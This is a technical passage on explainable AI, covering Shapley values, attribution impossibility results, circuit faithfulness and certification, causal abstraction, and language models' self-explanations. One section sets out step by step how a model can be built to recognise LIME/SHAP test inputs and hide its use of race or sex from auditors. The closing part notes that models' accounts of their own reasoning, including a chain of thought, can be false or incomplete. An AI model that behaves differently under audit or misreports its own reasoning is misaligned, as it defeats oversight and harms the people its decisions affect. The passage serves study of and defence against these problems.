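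The first three axioms are easy to defend to an applicant. She would be unlikely to ask for additivity, but without it the other three would allow many different scores.

### Adding up

Efficiency guarantees that all three values, 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6, add up to the rise from 0 to 1, but not that the values of some of the features add up to the effect of removing them. As the infidelity comparison showed, removing both collateral and guarantor lowers the score by 1, although their values add up to 1/3.

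A second bank shows how much information is lost in the averaging. It approves anyone who has a steady income, or who has both collateral and a guarantor. Across the same six orders, income gets four credits, while collateral and guarantor get one each.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | income AND (collateral OR guarantor) | income OR (collateral AND guarantor) |
| Shapley values for row 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
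| Decision if she loses her income | refuse | approve |
| Decision if she has only her income | refuse | approve |

The applicant cannot tell from her Shapley values whether she would still get the loan after losing her job.

*Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017 for models with smooth scores, also adds up. Shapley values switch features on one by one, whereas integrated gradients moves all of them together along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*. It averages the gradient for feature *i* along this line and multiplies the result by the total change in that feature:

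IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> ( *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) ) dα.

The small changes along the line add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show why one might prefer this sum to the gradient at the input alone. Their model has one feature and computes 1 − e<sup>−5*x*</sup>. Its score rises by 0.993 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but the curve is almost flat at *x* = 1, with a gradient of 0.034. The gradient there makes the feature look unimportant, while integrated gradients gives it the whole 0.993.

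To apply the method to the loan rule, we need scores for values between "no" (0) and "yes" (1). One formula that agrees with all eight rows is

income × (collateral + guarantor − collateral × guarantor).

On the straight line, all three features equal α. Income gets ∫(2α − α²)dα = 2/3 and each of the others gets ∫(α − α²)dα = 1/6, the same as the Shapley values. Squaring income in the formula leaves all eight decisions unchanged, but integrated gradients then gives 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, but they differ because the method uses the model's outputs for fractional inputs, such as half a guarantor, which no real applicant can have.

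### Another baseline

The axioms fix the Shapley values only after someone chooses a baseline to compare the applicant with. The table gives the values for the same approval under four baselines.

| Compared with | Income | Collateral | Guarantor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 8, who has nothing | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Row 4, who has only income | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Row 5, who lacks only income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
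| The average over all eight rows | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |

In its letter, the bank credited her income, which is right when she is compared with row 5. Her income explains none of the difference from row 4, because both applicants have an income, so for that comparison the employee who mentioned collateral gave the better explanation.

The same happens in real networks. Sturmfels and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey review, found that switching integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most features' contributions. Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a fault in itself, since different baselines correspond to different questions. They object only when researchers don't state the baseline or present one answer as the correct one. That seems right, but it means that "the Shapley value of income" is not a definite quantity until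 the baseline is specified.

### What nobody can infer from the numbers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of the problem with the two banks. They imagine a user who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes a little. She has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income and that it falls. Her *specificity* is the chance that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and her *sensitivity* is the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which she does worst. A coin flip gives ½ for each, and any other way of guessing without looking also gives a total of 1. The theorem has four conditions:

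1. The attributions add up to the model's score minus its average score over the baseline.
2. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would have if its function were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues call this *linearity*.
3. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and some of the baseline lies outside the small range the user asks about.
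4. The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

Under these conditions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

so the user can't be sure of doing better than a guess. SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy the first two conditions.

The proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income and is 0.6 for an applicant who earns £40,000. The first condition requires income's attribution to be 0.6 minus the average score over the baseline. If that average is also 0.6, the attribution is zero, whether the score is rising, falling or flat around £40,000. Changing the scores at incomes far from £40,000 can shift the average enough to produce any attribution, without changing how the score behaves near £40,000, which is what the applicant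 cares about. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because such a model can depend on only one of them.

People do make this inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the values.

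To test whether trained models behave better than the worst case in the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the model's score, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, probably because both tasks concern small changes near the input. On images, every method was close to chance.

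Despite the theorem, attributions recover a model's behaviour exactly if the model is a weighted sum, and the gradient is enough if the question is only about very small changes to the input. In other cases, one can skip the attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might contain a watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence on those pixels more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. That is practical for one precise question, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the method impractical for exploring a whole photograph.

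### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) raises a different objection, about the prediction being explained rather than the effect of small changes to the inputs. The paper calls a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason for that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. Its example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and 0 in every other case.

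Suppose all four features are off, so the output is 0. Switching on feature 2, 3 or 4 alone changes the output to 1. Feature 1 is irrelevant because it makes no difference while those three stay off. SHAP scores usually define *v*(*S*) as the average output over all inputs that match this input on the features in *S*. Under that definition, the irrelevant feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the other three have −0.12 each.

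The dummy axiom does not help here, because feature 1 affects the output for *other* inputs. When nothing else is known, learning that feature 1 is off doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value includes that rise. The same problem occurs in a milder form in the loan model. The applicant in row 5 has no income, so the bank refuses her whatever else she has, but her collateral still gets a value of 1/24.

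Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. Counted by input instead of by rule, this happens in about 10 percent of cases, and an irrelevant feature ranks first outright in fewer than 0.2 percent. These counts treat every rule as equally likely, although most of the rules look more like random tables than anything training would produce. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but it does not show that they are frequent in practice.

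Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explaining models. Their arithmetic is right, but whether their conclusion holds depends on how a reader interprets the numbers. The value 0.17 correctly measures how much a feature shifts the average output, but it is badly misleading if read as showing what this output depended on, which is how most people would read a ranking of important features.

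### Changing the value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. The new function gives a set of features the value 1 if the set is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no feature gets a negative score. A feature is relevant exactly when adding it makes some insufficient set sufficient, so relevant features get positive scores and irrelevant ones get zero.

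One of their examples is a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, it outputs 3/2 if feature 2 is on and −1/2 if it isn't. When both features are on, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but fixing it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if done before fixing feature 2 and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if done after. These effects cancel, so feature 1's usual Shapley value is zero.

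| Prediction | Usual scores | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four features, all off | 0.17, −0.12, −0.12, −0.12 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two features, both on | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| Refusal in row 5 | −11/24, 1/24, 1/24 | 1, 0, 0 |

The repair has drawbacks. The new scores always add up to 1, so they no longer show how far the score moved or in which direction. They also don't distinguish the two banks, since the applicant in row 1 gets 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 from both. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose usual SHAP scores are quick to compute.

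*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a practical tool that estimates the repaired scores by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it checks whether a set of features is sufficient only against a sample of inputs, so a feature with a score of zero may still be relevant on an input outside the sample. The paper compares the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of flowers and 0.0 for handwritten digits. The paper reports "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which is too strong for the flowers. The digit images have hundreds of pixels, so two lists of five could easily have nothing in common even if the methods broadly agreed. The paper also extends the critique to models with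 continuous inputs and outputs, and calls for researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many studies that relied on SHAP.

With so many choices behind each number, readers at least need to know which ones the researcher made. In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions:

- *The question:* the model and the output it explains, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
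- *The method:* the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error.
- *The evidence:* whether the attribution changes when someone scrambles the model, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known ways the method can fail in that setting.

It is a proposal, not an agreed standard. A lender that filled it in honestly would remove most of the ambiguity described so far, but an applicant cannot check whether the lender did so honestly.

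### Models that recognise the test

A dishonest lender can even leave the explanation software alone and tamper with the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. The altered inputs that both tools use often look unlike real records, so a model can learn to recognise them. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Build the discriminatory model that will make the real decisions.
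2. Build a harmless model that ignores race and sex.
3. Make altered copies of real records, as LIME or SHAP would, and train a third model to tell them from the originals.
4. Combine the three, so that records that look real go to the discriminatory model and the rest go to the harmless one.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German borrowers. Their discriminatory models used only race or sex, and they report that LIME and SHAP, run with standard software, did not flag race or sex as important for any test case.

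The wrapper that raised a text classifier's comprehensiveness score exploits the same weakness. SHAP values can be computed correctly and satisfy the axioms but still miss the combined model's use of race, because their definition includes the model's scores on artificial inputs, where it ignores race. An auditor would probably do better to change only the race in a real record, since the altered copy would look much more like a genuine applicant.

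*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) argues that counterfactuals can be manipulated too, and *SHLIME* (2025) builds a defence starting from the attack by Slack and colleagues. As a remedy, Sarpong and Commey recommend altering inputs only in realistic ways, but this requires another model to generate realistic inputs, and somebody then has to check that model. They also review attacks on the input instead of the model, in which an imperceptible change to an image leaves the prediction almost the same but produces a very different heat map. This is possible because many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at edges, so a small step across an edge barely changes the score but changes the gradient abruptly.

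### Proving that the computation ran

A bank that keeps its model secret has simpler ways to cheat. It could decide with one model and explain another, switch models for certain customers, or rerun the explanation with different settings until the result looks harmless. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) rules these out with cryptography, using LIME as the explanation method.

Their system relies on two tools. A *commitment* is like a sealed envelope that the bank publishes. Nobody can read the model's weights from it, and the bank can't later swap them for others. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the customer that a calculation on those hidden weights was correct without revealing them. For each application, the exchange works like this:

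1. The bank has already committed to its weights and to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends her details and a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which altered copies of her record LIME will use, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The bank returns its decision, the explanation and a proof that the committed model scored those copies and that LIME's weighted sum fits the scores almost as well as any could.
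4. The customer's computer checks the proof.

To keep the proof short, the bank proves only that its weighted sum is within a small margin of the best one. This takes much less work than repeating the whole search inside the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets about income and credit, using 300 altered copies for each explanation. They also tested BorderLIME, a version that first looks for a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. BorderLIME helps when an applicant is so far from the threshold that all her altered copies get the same answer. The table gives averages for the neural networks.

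| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the bank to make the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time for the customer to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The worst figures across the tested versions of standard LIME were about 1.5 minutes, 0.12 seconds and 13 KB. These are low enough for a loan decision, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the bank's side ran on a server with 64 processors. Converting the weights to a form that the proof software accepts reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

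A valid proof shows that the stated procedure ran on the committed model. It doesn't show that LIME's weighted sum describes that model well, or that the model wasn't trained to produce misleading explanations. A bank could train a network to discriminate against real applicants but not against LIME's altered copies, commit to those weights, and issue a correct proof with every misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this. The bank would also have to prove how it trained the model, which other cryptographers are working on.

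## Explanations in terms of a network's internal parts

Shapley values and sufficient reasons depend only on which outputs a model gives for which inputs, so they cannot show which of its parts produce those outputs. A circuit is meant to identify these parts. It is the subset of a network's components claimed to produce a given behaviour. Researchers test circuits by *patching*, which means running the network while overwriting the activations of the components outside the circuit. If the network still produces the behaviour, the circuit was enough to produce it, at least with those replacement values.

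### A circuit for completing a sentence

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They wanted to know how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from some words in a text to others. Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to 26 of them, which mainly carry out three steps:

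1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

They measured the behaviour as the right name's score minus the wrong name's, averaged over many such sentences. For the whole network, the average was 3.56.

To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all the heads outside it with averages over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. Setting the activations to zero removes both pieces of information, and it gave noisy results.

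Let *F*(*M*) be the average difference for the whole network *M*, and *F*(*C*) the difference when only the circuit *C* works normally. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- *Faithfulness:* |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- *Completeness:* |*F*(*M* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit, so that the circuit and the network also respond alike to damage.
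- *Minimality:* for every component *v* of the circuit, there is some set *K* of the others for which |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)| is large, so that *v* matters at least when those others are missing.

The circuit recovered 87 percent of the network's difference, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Each of its heads passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 percent.

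Completeness matters because a network can have backup parts. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the difference fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without these backups had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1, better than the full circuit's, but it was easy to show that it was incomplete. The full circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But it failed their strictest test of completeness, a deliberate search for bad cases, which found a subset with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour itself.

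Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made the model prefer the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. They concede that somebody could have thought of this test without the circuit. The result is still useful evidence, because the prediction could have failed and was tested on sentences that weren't used to find the circuit.

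### The same circuit under other patches

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the patching method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, evaluated the same circuit with a different test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Patch connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher, in one version with a median well over 100% |
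| Take replacement values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Disregard the word positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The last change can alter the score, because averaging before computing percentages gives a different result from averaging afterward. Suppose the network's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs add up to 5, so the circuit recovers 100 percent. But the percentages for each sentence are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Both kinds of average also hide large errors on individual sentences, a few of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

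Some of these choices have a right answer. As Miller and colleagues point out, a circuit that consists of connections should be tested by patching connections. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network whose weights had been compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the network. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and penalized three circuit-finding algorithms for missing it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of patch as the algorithms, all three found it perfectly.

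In GPT-2, patching with zeros tests whether a circuit can predict that a name comes next and select which name, while patching with averages tests only the selection. A circuit that does both and a circuit that only selects the name could both be correct, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher reports which patch produced it.

### Certifying a circuit

All these tests use a finite sample of inputs and patches, so a circuit that passes may fail on inputs just outside the sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They use a verifier, the kind of solver that checks sufficient reasons for neural networks.

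Let *f*<sub>G</sub>(*z*) be the network's output on an input *z*, and *f*<sub>C</sub>(*z* | α) the output when only the circuit works normally and the other components have the fixed activations α. The region *Z* contains every image whose pixels all lie within a small distance of a chosen image's. Hadad and colleagues certify two properties:

- *Input robustness:* | *f*<sub>C</sub>(*z* | α) − *f*<sub>G</sub>(*z*) | ≤ δ for every *z* in *Z*, with α held constant, for example at zero.
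- *Patching robustness:* | *f*<sub>C</sub>(*x* | α) − *f*<sub>G</sub>(*x*) | ≤ δ for each chosen image *x* and every α that the network produces on some input in *Z*.

A verifier normally examines one network, while these properties compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of it into a single larger network:

1. In the copy, only the circuit works normally.
2. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the copy's other components stay at α. For patching robustness, the copy receives *x* and the original receives an image *z* from the region. Extra wiring carries the original's activations on *z* into the copy's non-circuit components.
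3. The verifier searches the region for an image that makes the copy's output differ by more than δ from the network's output on the image being explained.
4. If it proves that there is none, the circuit has the property.

The deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons can find a circuit when applied to a network's components instead of its input features. It keeps a removal only if a verifier certifies the remaining components.

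### Four grades of minimality

For sufficient reasons, one pass of this algorithm always ends in a minimal one. Circuits don't always behave so well. In a toy network from Hadad and colleagues, two inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are each 0 or 1, and so are the outputs of six components:

*v*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub>; *v*<sub>2</sub> = *v*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>; *v*<sub>4</sub> = *v*<sub>5</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>; *v*<sub>6</sub> = 0.

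The network combines all six components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Pairs of equal components cancel, so the output is always *x*<sub>2</sub>. A circuit counts as faithful here if the XOR of its components is also *x*<sub>2</sub> for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why it misses the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six | Removing *v*<sub>6</sub> changes nothing |
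| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>3</sub> | Removing *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> together leaves *v*<sub>1</sub>, which is enough |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it is faithful | *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>4</sub> | *v*<sub>1</sub> alone is a smaller faithful circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | *v*<sub>1</sub> | |

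(For the first grade, Hadad and colleagues give the circuit of *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>5</sub>, but removing any one of those five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

Adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, as when *v*<sub>1</sub> is faithful but *v*<sub>1</sub> with *v*<sub>2</sub> is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if additions never do this. They also prove that three conditions together guarantee this: one certifies both kinds of robustness together, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could also come from a single input in that region. The last condition is hard to meet. For instance, if two neurons respond to the same pixel, usually no single image can give one neuron its value from image A and the other its value from image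 B.

Under the same conditions, faithful circuits and blocking sets have a duality like the one between sufficient reasons and contrastive sets. A *blocking set* is a set of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set that shares a component with every known blocking set is therefore a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs on handwritten digits, the one-pass circuit was exactly that size, so no smaller faithful circuit exists in those cases.

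### Rates and running times

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks, the last of which estimates a control value for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. They compared certified circuits with ordinary ones, which they found by checking the output on a few sample images with the other components set to zero. The table gives the share of ordinary circuits that had each of the properties certified circuits have by construction.

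| Network | Property | Ordinary circuits that have it | Average certified circuit | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Input | 19.2% | 15.8 of 34 neurons | 10 minutes |
| | Patching | 58.0% | 17.0 of 34 | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | Input | 27.6% | 29.6 of 48 filters | 17 minutes |
| | Patching | 38.0% | 34.3 of 48 | 48 minutes |
| Colour photographs | Input | 46.5% | 19.2 of 72 filters | 50 minutes |
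| | Patching | 46.4% | 65.6 of 72 | 90 minutes |
| Taxiing | Input | 9.5% | 6.8 of 8 filters | 3 minutes |
| | Patching | 57.1% | 5.4 of 8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second on average, and its circuits were usually about as large. Using average activations instead of zeros did not reliably help with patching. The percentages leave out circuits on which the verifier ran out of time. These made up 31 percent of the circuits in the patching test on colour photographs and at most 12 percent elsewhere.

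Ordinary circuits pass at low rates partly because the criterion is strict, requiring the circuit's score to stay numerically close to the network's. When Hadad and colleagues required only that a digit's predicted class keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73 percent of ordinary circuits passed the input test. Certification can also make a circuit too large to explain much. The patching circuits for colour photographs keep nine-tenths of the filters. When the researchers allowed five times as much change to each pixel of a digit, certified circuits grew from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models, are also still hard to verify.

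### Grading an explanation by the proof it permits

A certificate guarantees that a circuit is enough, but it doesn't describe what the circuit's components do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to grade such descriptions. The researcher uses the description to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good description makes the proof short, because it shows which cases need no separate check. It also makes the bound tight, because the parts it leaves out matter little. The proof must assume those parts take their worst possible values, whereas Wang and colleagues gave them average ones.

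Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the whole number just below it, then copies the number with the most weight. They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to check it.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
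|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries all 16.8 million inputs | about 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | about 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| The full description, in the best short proof | about 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. These checks are enough because the network must be right on any given input if it is right on all such simpler inputs that use only that input's numbers and have the same largest and last numbers. The third proof is another 16 times shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees is a quarter lower. Some other proofs of the same length guarantee almost no accuracy.

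Several of the short proofs assume that the weight a number receives depends only on its size. This assumption is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the bounds were tighter where it was more accurate, even when the proofs were the same length. The relationship was fairly loose, and Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, but it supports using bounds to measure faithfulness. Unlike a patching score, a bound also can't look good merely because the researcher chose a lenient patch.

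Small errors are the main obstacle. The network computes the weights by multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers), and the product is very close to a much simpler matrix. A proof that simplifies the product directly loses little. One that simplifies each matrix separately has to assume that the errors combine in the worst way, so its limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. By analogy, a hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, but if their signs were random, the sum would typically be about 0.1. In a deep network, the problem would recur at every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel, and suggest arguing about typical cases instead of the worst case. That might make the method work on larger networks, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

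Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since adopted the approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for mechanistic explanations from any source, because a single test rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

### Swapping values between a network and a program

Another way to test what the parts do is to compare the network with a simpler program. Suppose someone claims that a network makes the bank's loan decisions in two steps:

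1. *backing* = collateral OR guarantor
2. decision = income AND *backing*

The applicant in row 4 has only income and the applicant in row 7 has only a guarantor, so the bank refuses both. If we run the program on row 4 but replace the value of *backing* with its value from row 7, the program approves. If the network works the same way, some of its activations must represent *backing*, and copying those activations from its run on row 7 into its run on row 4 should make it approve too. The program is a *causal abstraction* of the network if such swaps always have the same effect in both. In practice, researchers report the share of tested swaps on which the two agree, called *interchange-intervention accuracy*. Replacing Texas with California inside Claude was an informal experiment of this kind.

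The test requires a mapping that specifies which activations represent *backing*. That variable's value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train the mapping. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the mapping is unrestricted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that this includes networks with random weights.

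The loan example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the network's first layer only copies the three features, and the rest of the network looks the applicant up in a stored list. A flexible enough mapping can calculate "collateral OR guarantor" from the copies and carry out the swap by changing the copied guarantor from "no" to "yes". The network then approves, as predicted, even though the mapping calculates *backing* and the network never does.

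Allowing only simple mappings prevents this, but the result then depends on an assumption about how networks store information. If no simple mapping works, the network may still compute *backing* and store it in a more complicated way.

### Two paths to the same output

Circuits have a similar problem even without a flexible mapping. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is *A* OR *B*. Either component reproduces the output perfectly when the other is set to zero. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between *A* alone and *B* alone, and it rules out the circuit with both, which is the only one that includes everything the network uses.

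Further interventions can settle the question here. If *X* is 0 and someone sets *A* to 1, the network outputs 1. The *B*-only circuit still predicts 0, and the *A*-only circuit fails in the same way when someone sets *B* to 1. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reject both circuits, because removing *A* from the *A*-only circuit destroys the behaviour, while removing it from the network does not. Hadad and colleagues' patching test would reject both too, provided the region includes both values of *X*.

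Large networks are harder because nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively. They found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even among those that were both faithful and minimal, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports. In a separate study that year, they found that small changes in the experiment lead to different circuits.

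### Comparing with random networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of points at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for explanations of neural networks: apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If *n* of *B* random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the *p*-value is

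*p* = (1 + *n*) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p*-value means that a network without training would rarely have produced so good a score.

The experiments use *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations, and 100 random copies of each network. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Another model's last layers encoded the locations of places better than copies that kept the original word representations but had random layers after them.

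If a probe fails the test, its success is no evidence that training taught the network to compute sentiment. The information may still be present, because the words of a review reveal a good deal about its sentiment and some of this survives a pass through random layers. Several incompatible explanations might all beat the random copies, so passing the test does not make an explanation correct. The paper therefore also asks researchers to state which interventions an explanation has to predict and which alternatives they considered, and to report every explanation that fits equally well.

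Defenders of mechanistic explanations can reply that a network runs one particular computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, given by its internal structure, and that researchers should try to match it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute that such an explanation may exist, but points out that researchers still need evidence that singles it out.

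For some circuits, having several answers is harmless. The applicant in row 1 has two minimal sufficient reasons, and both are true. "*A* is enough" and "*B* is enough" are also both true of the two-path network, and a researcher goes wrong only by presenting one as the whole mechanism. Competing algorithms are a more serious problem for a programmer, because the effect of her edit depends on which one the network runs.

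## How much language models' own explanations reveal

A self-explanation is written in ordinary sentences, so anyone can read it, unlike an attribution or a circuit. But it can be false, as in Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. It is hard to measure how often this happens because free text has no fixed claim to test.

Suppose the bank lets a language model decide on loans, and the model writes about the applicant in row 1, "Her steady income makes her a reliable borrower, and her collateral adds security." Like the bank's letter, this explanation doesn't make clear whether she needed the income to get the loan or whether the income alone was enough. It also leaves out her guarantor, perhaps because the guarantor made no difference or to keep the explanation short.

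Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, get around this by asking for explanations that make only one claim. In their example, a model rejects a résumé for a software job. In a new conversation, they ask it to change at most five words so that it would recommend the candidate, and in a third they show it the edited résumé. The explanation is faithful if the model now recommends the candidate. The conversations have to be separate because otherwise the model might say yes to go along with the earlier request. They also told the models not to comment on their edits, since this method cannot check such comments.

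*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) questions whether tests based on altered inputs suit language models at all. A model may answer the same question differently on two runs, or change its answer when someone removes a comma. It may still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment is gone. Even asking for an explanation can change the answer. These are good reasons to repeat each test and use natural-looking alterations, but they don't make testing pointless.

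### Naming the cause and being the cause

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two easily confused kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *explanatory* faithfulness if it names what drove the answer, and *causal* faithfulness if the answer depends on it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but can still correctly name what did. A *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can cause the answer and still leave out what prompted the reasoning.

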